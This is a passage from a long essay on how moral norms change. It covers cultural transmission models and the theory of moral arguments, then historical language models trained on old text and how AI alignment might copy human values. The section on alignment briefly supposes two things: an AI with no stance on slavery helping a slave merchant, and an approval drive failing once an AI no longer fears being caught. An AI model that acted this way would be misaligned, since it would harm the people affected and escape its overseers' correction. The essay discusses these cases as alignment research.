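from A to B: 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 8/9 = 0.44

from B to A: 0.8 × 1/9 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.22

Switches to B are twice as likely as switches away from it, so the chain again settles at two-thirds B. Learners who watch more acts copy more faithfully, so both rates fall and the drift slows, but the ratio stays at two to one and the endpoint doesn't change. Well-informed learners with this prior could produce the 2 and 1 percent rates in the first example.

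Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky also tried this with chains of nine people, each of whom learned how two quantities were related from the previous person's guesses. Most chains ended with a simple rising line, even when they started with a falling or random pattern. However, a relationship between two quantities is very different from a moral norm.

The theorem also depends heavily on its assumptions. Learners who always choose the most likely norm can exaggerate a weak bias. If people learn from several others at once, a society may keep whichever norm was common at the start. A prior is everything a learner brings to the task, including what others taught her earlier, so a shared prior isn't necessarily innate.

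### Whom people copy

Henrich and Boyd (2002) argue in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* that whom people copy matters even when attractors are strong. One of their examples is farming contracts in Illinois, nearly all of which split the crop either equally or two-to-one in the landowner's favor. Simple ratios are easier to remember, so a learner who sees a more complex ratio may mistake it for one of these two.

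In their simulation, 200 people hold views that can fall anywhere between two attractors. Each learner ends up halfway between the view they observed and the nearer attractor. Learners also slightly prefer to copy people whose views lie towards one end, perhaps because those people are more successful. Someone at that end is only 5 percent more likely to be copied than someone at the other. Within a few rounds nearly everyone is close to one attractor or the other. After that the attractors no longer affect the outcome, and the small preference usually decides which view takes over.

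Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that this argument treats attraction as deterministic. If attraction is probabilistic, they argue, both attraction and selective copying affect the outcome. The two-norm example is consistent with their argument. If learners are 5 percent more likely to copy someone who holds A, that preference alone would eventually eliminate B. The learning bias alone would leave B at 67 percent, and the two together would leave it at about 32 percent.

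Conformity can also keep a society away from the norm its members would find easiest to learn. Henrich and Boyd suppose learners misjudge what another person believes 20 percent of the time. If each learner copies one person at random, a norm held by 80 percent of people falls to 68 percent in one generation and 61 percent in the next. But if learners look at ten people and adopt whichever norm seems most common, only about 2 percent of learners in a unanimous society mistakenly adopt a different norm. So two societies whose members have the same innate psychology can keep different norms for a very long time.

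### Disgust and table manners

The philosopher Shaun Nichols looked for a learning bias in the history of etiquette. He expected a rule to survive better if it forbids something people already find disgusting, because disgust makes the rule easier to remember and accept. In a 2002 paper, he tested this on rules from Erasmus's 1530 handbook of manners for boys.

Some of Erasmus's rules forbid disgusting acts, such as wiping your nose on your clothes, while others cover matters such as laying your napkin over your left shoulder or arm. Nichols had people judge which forbidden acts were disgusting and which rules were still part of good manners. Rules against disgusting acts were more likely to have survived.

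The test uses only one book. The judges had also grown up with the rules that survived, so they may have found some acts disgusting because their parents had taught them to avoid those acts. Elias, who drew on the same handbook, thought that manners had gradually made Europeans easier to disgust. Some of the rules also prevent disease, which gives people another reason to keep them. Still, this is a rare case in which someone used a feature of human psychology to predict which norms would last and then checked the prediction.

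Nichols suggested that sympathy has a similar effect on rules against harming others, because seeing someone suffer upsets most people from an early age. But if sympathy steers moral change, it must do so weakly, since societies tolerated slavery and judicial torture for thousands of years.

### The theory of moral arguments

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, test a theory that makes predictions about many issues at once. According to this theory, an opinion spreads if people can defend it better than its opposite by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty. They call this an argument advantage. The theory makes three assumptions:

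- Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal to some people, whom the theory calls conservatives, but not to others, whom it calls liberals.
- People sometimes hear an argument for another opinion, and occasionally an argument that appeals to them changes their mind.
- Only certain arguments can credibly support a given opinion. People usually defend gay marriage with fairness and liberty, for example, and oppose it with purity and authority.

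In the mathematical version, *q* is the share of liberals in the population. The shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the argument advantage are *l* and *c*. The share of the whole population who hold it is therefore:

m = q × l + (1 − q) × c

In each time step, a person has a small chance *d* of hearing someone else's argument. If that argument supports the opposite of their own opinion, they normally switch with probability *s*. Liberals are harder to move away from the advantaged opinion, and do so only with probability (1 − a) × s, where *a* is the size of the advantage, up to 1. The changes in one step are:

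change in l = d × s × [(1 − l) × m − (1 − a) × l × (1 − m)]

change in c = d × s × [(1 − c) × m − c × (1 − m)] = d × s × q × (l − c)

In each equation, the first term in the brackets represents people who adopt the advantaged opinion, and the second represents people who give it up. For conservatives, switching is equally easy in either direction, so everything cancels except the difference between the two groups.

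Suppose half the population is liberal, half of each group holds the opinion, *a* is 0.5 and d × s is 0.1. In the first step, support among liberals rises by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.125), or 1.25 percentage points. Support among conservatives doesn't change, because they hear equally many arguments on each side and find them equally persuasive. In the second step, support among conservatives rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.25, or 0.06 percentage points. In the model, this happens only because the shift among liberals means that slightly more of the arguments everyone hears favour the advantaged opinion.

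In the model, opinions change only if there are some liberals. Everybody then eventually agrees, and change is faster where the argument advantage is larger or there are more liberals. If Republicans correspond roughly to the model's conservatives, it cannot produce a reversal like the recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage. Their support was already lower than that of Democrats, so under the model it should have kept rising.

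### A test in 94 societies

To measure argument advantages, Strimling and colleagues recruited 965 people online in the United States and Greece. Participants gave their own opinion on each issue, then rated how well various arguments could support that opinion and the opposite one. The argument advantage is the difference between the two sides' average ratings for arguments based on harm, fairness and liberty. Americans and Greeks gave almost identical results.

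Strimling and colleagues then used international surveys going back to the 1980s to estimate how opinion had changed on 33 issues in 94 societies. They measured change in odds, meaning the number of people who hold an opinion divided by the number who don't. The odds of accepting homosexuality grew by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance in a country would rise from 20 percent to about 32 percent in ten years.

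| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.9 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.8 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.4 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.7 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.8 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | × 1.4 |
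| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.7 |

In two preregistered tests, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies and 0.54 for 15 issues in 14 societies. With all the data it was 0.63, which means that argument advantage accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between issues. The direction of change was also fairly consistent over time, with a correlation of 0.66 between earlier and later periods.

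There were fewer than 33 independent tests. Homosexuality, premarital sex and extramarital sex each appear twice on the list, and abortion appears three times. Nearly half the items concern sex, marriage, abortion or gender roles, so any cause that liberalised sexual morals would have produced much of the correlation.

The theory clearly failed on immigrants' rights, which are easy to defend as fair but lost support. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this happened because the number of migrants grew and people worried about the consequences, factors the theory doesn't include. That may be true, but a theory is hard to refute if any failure can be attributed to changed circumstances that weren't specified in advance. Contrary to the theory's prediction, acceptance of parents beating children also rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, although support for physical punishment had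 fallen in Sweden and the United States.

The theory has predicted opinion better than extending past trends. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used it to predict American opinion on 63 issues in 2018 from survey data up to 2010. The typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. When they started from 2016, the theory and the trends did about equally well.

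### What else could produce the pattern

A correlation across issues doesn't show that arguments changed anyone's mind. Inglehart's theory could also explain the pattern. If growing prosperity made people care less about purity and authority, opinions based on those values would lose support on every issue, even if nobody discussed the issues. The data fit this explanation about equally well, since an advantage in arguments about loyalty, authority and purity predicted change with a correlation of −0.65. Strimling and colleagues' model assumes that people's opinions change while their moral outlook stays fixed, whereas in Inglehart's theory the outlook itself changes. Governments and local populations might also be adopting the norms of a global elite.

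Causation could also run the other way. Strimling and colleagues measured argument advantages after most of the changes had happened, and people may more easily see the fairness of an opinion that has already won. In 1788 a Liverpool merchant could have argued that abolition would cause hardship and violate property owners' rights, and nobody knows what argument advantage a survey would have found then.

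Experiments could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which arguments people hear. According to Strimling and colleagues, experiments that measured opinions immediately afterwards have given mixed results, although one recent experiment supports their claim that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty are more persuasive in general.

### Hanson's case that values are drifting

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Our Big Oops*, agrees that culture carries values but thinks its recent changes are mostly harmful drift. He argues that cultures stay well adapted only if there are many of them, they change slowly, and those that work badly die out. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed the less successful ones. Today most elites share one world culture, activists change it quickly, and cultures rarely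 die out.

Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop, until fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish take over. There are roughly 400,000 Amish, and their population has been doubling about every twenty years. Ten more doublings would bring it to about 400 million in two centuries, if they keep having large families and most of their children keep staying in the community.

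"Adaptive" in this argument means good at surviving and leaving descendants, which is different from morally good. Slaveholding societies, for example, lasted for thousands of years. Hanson replies that people who want their values to have any long-term effect need descendants who will carry them.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a response on the blog Nothing Human, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that civilisation will collapse. It quotes Robert Boyd's view that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economic research. The LessWrong post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks who is supposed to regard drift as a problem, since selection between cultures is working as it should if the Amish replace people with liberal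 values. Hanson replies in a comment that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, and that the fall of a global culture would do widespread damage.

The survey data count against the version of Hanson's argument in which norms drift at random. If they did, a society's changes in one decade would do little to predict its changes in the next, but the global pattern stayed fairly consistent between periods. Similar changes in many countries are less of a problem for him, because he thinks their elites copy each other.

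Hanson also describes a predictable kind of drift that fits the data better. In his view, farming societies trained people to be hard-working, warlike, religious and obedient, against their natural inclinations. As the pressure on cultures eased, people began returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, democracy and promiscuity. This makes innate psychology an attractor, much as Sperber's theory allows, though Hanson doesn't think it leads somewhere good. However, the steady decline in acceptance of adultery doesn't fit a return to promiscuity.

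### How much a small bias can do

Even a small innate bias could matter to moral change. In the two-norm example, reversing the two rates of switching would give A the majority instead of B. The bias couldn't have produced either norm, and it has no effect until somebody proposes the alternative.

Even a weak bias can act quickly if people change their minds as adults. The 23 rounds of learning needed to halve the distance from two-thirds would take only 23 years if everyone reconsidered once a year. This could help reconcile weak biases with rapid change. However, studies that follow the same people find that most opinions settle early.

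Innate biases are also compatible with a great deal of learning. Carruthers points out in *Innateness in Mind* that innate traits can change, since babies dislike bitter tastes but adults can come to enjoy them. However, none of the evidence on moral change shows that the biases behind it are innate. In their moral judgments, people in every society surveyed relied more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity, but they could have learned to do so.

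Swapping babies between New York in 1906 and New York in 2020 would barely reveal a bias as weak as the one in the two-norm example. At least 98 in every 100 babies would grow up with the norm the adults around them taught, so an observer would probably conclude that innate psychology had no effect.

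## What do language models trained on old texts show?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Researchers can roughly imitate moving a baby from 1906 to 2020 by keeping the model the same and changing only the period of the text it learns from. Suppose that in one collection of books, "striking a disobedient child is" continues with "right" 70% of the time and "cruel" 30% of the time, and that these figures are reversed in a second collection. Without ever being struck, praised or loved, two identical models trained on these collections will tend to finish the sentence differently.

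These models have no hunger, no kin and no inborn desire for approval, so if they express different values, the difference must come from the texts they were trained on. But the people who wrote those texts had all three. The experiment can therefore show that text carries a period's values, but not that culture could have produced those values on its own. It also can't separate innate values from learned ones, since a model would pick up both from the same texts.

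### Models with a cut-off date

A historical language model is one trained only or mainly on text written before a chosen date. The table lists three of the main ones. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
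| Talkie-1930 | April 2026 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | June 2026 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |

Ranke-4B comes from the University of Zurich. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain that they trained it from scratch because instructions can't remove a modern model's knowledge of later events. Its versions share a design, so comparing the 1913 version's moral answers with the 1946 version's would come close to the ideal swap. Göttlich and colleagues write that such models reproduce a period's "normative judgments" more reliably than other methods, but give no measurements.

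TypewriterLM was trained on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 percent of it from books in Harvard's library. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested the model's command of language and whether its knowledge stopped at its cut-off date, but neither test measured moral attitudes. For the second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs, while a modern model's probabilities changed little across the centuries.

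Text written after a model's cut-off date can also get into its training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that their model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, probably because its training text included modern introductions and misdated books. Later attitudes could get in the same way, and they would be harder to spot than the name of a president.

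Training a model to hold a conversation adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias from the period. They then had Claude, a modern model, grade Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie to produce answers that Claude preferred, which they admit shapes its behaviour anachronistically. After this training, a smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made up of words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

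### Twelve moral questions

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, measured moral attitudes by turning questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey into unfinished sentences, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is". Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed every sentence with a one-word judgment and then a short reason. Because answers vary between attempts, Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 per question and looked at which side each model took most often.

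The two models gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions, which covered subjects such as married women's jobs, contraception, abortion, same-sex relations and women in high office. In the answers chosen to represent Talkie, the death penalty was justifiable because no punishment is too severe for murder, and hitting a misbehaving child was justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour, although answers to that question were split. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage described it as "unsuccessful" because racial differences were hostile to harmony.

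Two of those three reasons are predictions, so Talkie's verdicts may reflect the period's factual beliefs as much as its values.

The figure of ten out of twelve also exaggerates the general difference between the periods, because Yakura and colleagues wanted contested issues and, for the General Social Survey, began with the questions on which opinion had moved furthest. In 94 of 300 attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of answering it, so the researchers restricted it to two options.

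A bigger problem is that the learning systems differed. GPT-5.5 is far more capable, and OpenAI trained it further to give the kind of answers the company wanted, so some of the disagreement may come from OpenAI's decisions rather than from the change in the written record. A better comparison would be with the "modern twin" of Talkie that Levine and colleagues also built, which has the same design and used the same amount of computation but was trained on web pages. Yakura and colleagues recommend a matched comparison of this kind as a next step. The twin is still an imperfect control, because the two sets of text differ in subject matter as well as period, as the developers warn on talkie-lm, the project's code page.

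Talkie's answers agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight questions taken from Gallup. Coin tosses would agree with the majority on at least five questions 36 percent of the time. The polls also date from 1936 or later, so some of the mismatches could reflect changes of opinion after Talkie's training text ends. This check therefore doesn't settle whether Talkie's answers reflect the opinions of its period.

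In the same study, 121 people talked to Talkie, and many asked it about women, race and homosexuality. They often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by a different standard. European abolitionists had similarly condemned slavery while believing Africans inferior. If Talkie picked up that combination from its training text, the text contains some of the ways people of the time limited their own principles, as well as their moral verdicts.

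### Old text on top of a modern model

Training a model from scratch is expensive, and few texts survive from before 1700. For *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues therefore started with Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and trained it further on 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. They made a smaller and a larger model for each of nine centuries, as part of a proposal for teaching AI systems how morality progresses.

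The researchers measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, which they expanded from a set of moral dilemmas and two questionnaires. They asked each question in several forms and averaged the probability of a positive answer. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the same choice in three wordings would give a score of 0.7. They then grouped the scores into 19 dimensions, which cover the moral rules a model's answers favor in dilemmas, the considerations that affect its moral judgments, and the general view of the world its answers express.

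Qiu and colleagues also report that religion was most prominent in the sixteenth century and that its prominence fell sharply after the seventeenth. They found this by analysing the texts directly, without questioning the models. The result fits the history of the Reformation and the Enlightenment, but it may partly reflect differences in the kinds of text they had from each century, such as sermons or court filings. Their document counts and average lengths imply that about 69 percent of all the text comes from one collection of legal documents, while another collection supplies English books printed up to 1700.

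The models may also retain modern values. Each century's model started as Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mostly recent text, and was then trained further on much less old text. The 38 gigabytes of old text come to only around 10 billion tokens. The questionnaires used to test the models are also modern.

Before researchers can use ProgressGym's method to measure past values, they need to know how much its models still reflect the present. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this for 1905 to 1914. When they asked GPT-4o to continue a passage from the period in the same style, a program trained to date prose mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples didn't help. A smaller version of GPT-4o did much better after further training on about 2,000 passages,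 and the dates the program assigned to its output were almost indistinguishable from those it assigned to real period text.

People were harder to fool. Experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real book.

| Source of the answer | How often experts picked it as real |
|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| Smaller GPT-4o, trained further on period text | 30% |
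| GPT-4o | 10% |
| Smaller GPT-4o, no further training | 4% |

An earlier attempt had worked poorly because experts, judging answers one at a time, found it hard to decide "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start. The model in this test had been given only about 200 period passages, far fewer than ProgressGym's models, so the 30 percent is not an estimate of how well ProgressGym's models would do.

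Newer models are better at imitating period writing. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. For tasks that required writing a passage or a line of dialogue for a particular setting, they scaled the scores so that authentic passages averaged 90. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4, and the conversational version of Talkie 32.9. Talkie ranked first when models were tested on the probability they assigned to the authentic answer, but no model did well enough for historians to rely on its probabilities.

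The modern models overplayed whatever now seems strange about the past, filling dialogue with "thee" and "thou" and making women exaggeratedly pious. A researcher who used such a model to measure moral change would therefore tend to overestimate it. Modern assumptions that survive further training, as in ProgressGym, would lower the estimate.

### Whose values survive in an archive?

Even a perfect model of old text might misrepresent the people who lived then. Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that these systems model surviving archives and not past minds or populations. Who could write, which genres printers favoured and what libraries kept all affect the result. He distinguishes three levels of claim, each needing more support than the last. Applied to Talkie's answer about hitting children, they might look like this:

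| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Textual | Surviving English texts from before 1931 tend to support hitting children who misbehave |
| Discursive | Writers of the period publicly defended the practice, and gave preventing worse behaviour as a reason |
| Population-level | Most people in 1930 approved of it |

A model's output bears most directly on the first claim. Testing the second requires a historian to check who was writing and for whom, and testing the third requires evidence from outside the archive. Little such evidence exists for 1930, because Gallup's polls began in 1935.

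The gap between the first and third levels can be large. If the 40 percent of a town who approved of bull-baiting wrote 80 percent of the surviving pages about it, a model that learned those pages perfectly would produce approving text four times in five. In 1906 the *New York Times* printed its defence of Ota Benga's exhibition, while much of what the Black ministers said against it was never written down. A model trained on that year's text would probably underrepresent the opposition.

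Archives also contain disagreements that a single model can blur, since people in a period such as the 1880s did not all share one view. One question in Chronologic is about how important the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British government commission gave him much of the credit in 1882, while the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had led the way. When Underwood, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong social setting for each question, its score on writing tasks fell from 68 to 54.

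### Expressing a value and being moved by it

These projects suggest that writing contains enough of a period's values for a system without human drives to express many of them, even on questions nobody asked it during training. This makes it more plausible that children could learn such values from the people around them, but it doesn't show that they do. Children hear far fewer words than the 260 billion tokens used to train Talkie, and unlike the model, they feel hunger, affection and a wish to please.

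Holding a value also means caring about something and acting on it, but Talkie's sentence completions show only something like judging. The girl who had learned to value obedience gave up sweets for it, whereas neither Talkie nor GPT-5.5 had to give up anything to produce text condemning or approving of a marriage.

People can also learn what others valued without adopting those values. After talking to Talkie, participants lowered their rating of how much people a hundred years ago valued kindness and honesty, from 5.5 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. But they were not significantly more likely than people who had talked to GPT-5.5 to say the conversation had made them reconsider their own values.

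GPT-6 Astra shows even more clearly that expressing a view is different from holding it. When asked for a passage from 1884, it writes prose that a dating program usually places within four years of that date, and it can then immediately write as someone from 2026. A Victorian who disapproved of divorce could not have stopped disapproving on request.

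## Which part of the source of human values must an AI reproduce?

A language model can write like a Victorian without caring about anything Victorians cared about. People who want an AI to act on human values, and not just describe them, have to decide which part of the source of those values to copy into it.

| What to reproduce | What the builders would need | Hard case from moral history |
|---|---|---|
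| Innate drives | A full account of evolved human motives | The same drives produced slaveholders and abolitionists |
| Drives and human-like learning | The drives, a learning system and an upbringing | Children can learn cruelty from people they admire |
| Present-day culture | Texts, people's ratings of answers, or a written code | Respectable opinion in 1750 accepted the slave trade |
| The process of moral change | A record of past changes, and a way to tell improvement from decline | Values have also changed for the worse |

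### The drives alone

Some writers on AI safety want to define human values through evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the mind. An AI would investigate which motives evolution gave to nearly everyone, such as wanting safety, fair treatment and pleasant surroundings, and take those as its target. The appeal is that scientists can test claims about evolved motives, whereas philosophers have argued about right and wrong for more than two thousand years without agreeing.

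Abolition shows that reproducing human drives isn't enough. A slave merchant in Liverpool and an abolitionist petitioner in Manchester had the same drives, so an AI couldn't work out which of them to side with from a complete list of those drives.

Defenders reply that an AI should align only with the values humans share and take no position on the rest. This gives the AI a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose slavery could continue, slavery could end, or everyone could die. The merchant prefers these outcomes in that order, and the petitioner swaps the first two. Both rank everyone dying last, so an AI aligned with their shared ranking would refuse to kill everyone but take no position on slavery.

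That may be enough for someone whose main worry is human extinction. But an AI with no view on slavery would help the merchant equip his next ship if he asked. The captives on board would have agreed with the petitioner, but under this rule their wishes don't count as long as the merchant disagrees.

Defenders can add conditional rules to the target. For example, if people who grow up in danger reliably care more about group unity, that response is part of the shared psychology. Critics object that values taken from evolution will also be tribal, since concern for all of humanity is recent and unusual in history. Defenders answer that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe. They may be right, but they reach this conclusion by reflecting on modern conditions rather than by consulting a list of drives.

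### Drives and an upbringing

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at Astera, studies how to make brain-like AI safe. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns during a person's life, which includes the cortex, and a part that evolution specified in detail, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies innate drives and works much like a reward function.

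Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) concentrates on two drives, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. Approval reward makes them feel good when they think that someone they like or admire thinks well of them. People have reversed versions of both drives for their enemies, whose suffering they enjoy, and Byrnes would rather leave these out of an AI. He doesn't think sympathy is enough, because a powerful AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap them all to tables and give them heroin. Approval reward could counteract this by leading the AI to take pride in following norms and respecting people's wishes.

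Culture can instill almost any norm through approval. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and mock readers, she will probably see walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit. If her friends were bookish, she would think the opposite. This resembles the earlier example of two girls who learned different values from adults' smiles. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms in this way since early in human history.

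Byrnes argues in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026) that raising an AI in a loving family would not replace the need for innate drives. He notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and that somebody lost a limb in some of these cases. Loving care would have even less effect on a rock. Kindness affects a child because the child has innate mechanisms that respond to it, and engineers would have to build something similar into an AI.

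Shard theory, which AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, gives innate drives a smaller role. On this view, genes can't directly specify a motive such as a love of justice, because each brain has to learn the concept of justice for itself. Genes supply a general ability to learn and some fairly simple rewards. Learning then builds many separate motives, or shards, each of which influences behaviour in certain situations. For example, a child who enjoys juice may acquire a motive to look for it whenever she is in a kitchen. If shard theory is right, engineers need to reproduce fewer drives, but the course of an AI's training matters more.

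Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, also gives culture a larger role. If she is right that humans don't genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for handling rules, AI builders would have to supply even some of the mechanisms of moral thinking through upbringing.

These theories all allow people with the same drives to acquire different values, so moral history isn't evidence for one over another. But it does show how much depends on upbringing. Byrnes thinks raising an AI with the right drives in a loving family would probably work, but would be slow. An AI that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain could get through 20 years of experience in about a week, so thousands of hours of conversation at human speed would take up most of its training time. He suggests it could learn mainly by watching videos, with labels to show which people it should admire.

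Whoever wrote those labels would be choosing which culture's values the AI learned. In Liverpool in 1780, they would probably have labeled leading slave merchants as admirable, and an AI with the same drives as a human could have learned to take pride in the slave trade.

Byrnes accepts that the effects of an AI's early training matter, but he expects them to weaken as the AI keeps learning in the real world. The lasting antisemitism of Germans born in the 1930s is a reason to worry about which effects might remain.

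He also worries that an AI might be wrong about which beings matter morally. It might care as little about people as people care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Humans seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, but culture affects the doubtful cases, such as whether bees matter. Byrnes is inclined to make an AI care specifically about people and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. Farm animals would then be no better off until people cared more about them.

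A drive for approval might also stop working in an AI that no longer needed to fear getting caught. Byrnes thinks that pride in being honest can survive a great difference in power, but won't always. The United Nations diplomats in New York fit this view, since many obeyed parking rules that nobody enforced, but they did so less reliably the longer they stayed.

### Present-day culture

Companies that make language models mostly start with culture. They train a model on a huge amount of text, have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Some also write down the values they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude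 should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic says this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

Training an AI on a society's writing doesn't necessarily reproduce that society's average opinion. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). One describes a boy laughing at an amputee on the subway, and another describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. He compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

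The models tended to judge cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. The biggest difference was over loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

The study is stronger evidence that a company's decisions affect which parts of a culture its model expresses than that better models anticipate moral change. The differences do run in the direction that the theory of moral arguments expects public opinion to move, but there are more ordinary explanations. The human ratings were about ten years old. Companies also train their models to be honest and inoffensive, and the disloyal employee is being honest. Kirgis couldn't tell which stage of training produced the differences, and the models he tested date from 2025 or earlier.

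A model that matched public opinion perfectly would reproduce the public's moral mistakes. Suppose engineers had aligned an AI in London in 1750. That year Parliament passed an act to expand trade with Africa, partly so that the colonies could buy enough slaves at reasonable prices. The people rating the AI's answers would have been literate Britons, none of them enslaved on a plantation. If asked whether the slave trade was wrong, the AI would probably have said that it was lawful, useful and compatible with the Bible.

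If many people took their opinions from this AI, they might never have changed their minds. This is value lock-in, the fixing of one period's values so that later correction becomes unlikely. A small model with invented numbers shows how it could happen. Suppose that 5 percent of people oppose slavery in 1750, and that in each decade other people persuade a fifth of the rest to join them. At the end of the decade, 30 percent of the population, whatever they had come to think, adopt the opinion the AI gives them:

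next share opposed = 0.7 × (B + 0.2 × (1 − B)) + 0.3 × A

B is the share of people who oppose slavery at the start of the decade, and A is the share of the AI's answers that oppose it. If nobody updates the AI, A stays at 0.05. If its builders retrain it every decade on current opinion, A equals B.

| Year | No AI | AI retrained every decade | AI fixed in 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 24% | 18% | 18% |
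| 1780 | 51% | 40% | 30% |
| 1800 | 69% | 55% | 34% |
| 1850 | 90% | 79% | 35% |

With the fixed AI, opposition to slavery never gets past about 35 percent, because the AI returns people to the old view as fast as others persuade them to leave it. A retrained AI avoids this but still delays a majority by a decade or two. A real AI might also have helped opponents of slavery write and distribute pamphlets, which the model leaves out.

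Human oversight partly addresses value lock-in, because it lets people correct an AI after they change their minds. In 1750, though, the overseers would have been men like those who passed the act on the African trade. If the AI had started to condemn slavery, they might have treated this as a fault and retrained it.

Byrnes describes the general problem as a dilemma. If an AI's builders fix certain values, such as opposition to torture, they rule out some moral growth and may create a system that copes badly with new technology and ideas. If they don't fix any, they can't predict what the AI will come to want. He leans towards leaving values open, since human societies already live with that risk.

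### The process of moral change

Instead of copying the values of 1750 or 2026, an AI could learn how values change. Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym, the collection of models retrained on text from nine different centuries, as a place to practise this. The model for each century stands in for the people of its time. An AI questions it, learns from its answers, then moves on to the next century. There are three tasks:

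- Follow: match the values of each century as they change.
- Predict: match the values of later centuries before reaching them.
- Coevolve: interact with models that also learn from the AI, so that its answers affect how their values develop. The score depends on how closely those models then resemble the ones trained on later centuries' texts.

The score for Follow adds up the similarity between the AI's scores on the 19 dimensions of value and the current century's scores. A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of scores have the same proportions. In the other two tasks, similarity to later centuries counts for more.

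Qiu and colleagues compared retraining the AI on each century's preferences with training it on a projection of past trends. If support for some answer had risen from 30 to 40 percent between two centuries, for example, a straight-line projection would put it at 50 percent in the next. The table shows results for one common training method, direct preference optimisation, when each century's AI built on the previous one.

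| Approach | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Simpler projection of trends | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| More complex projection | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

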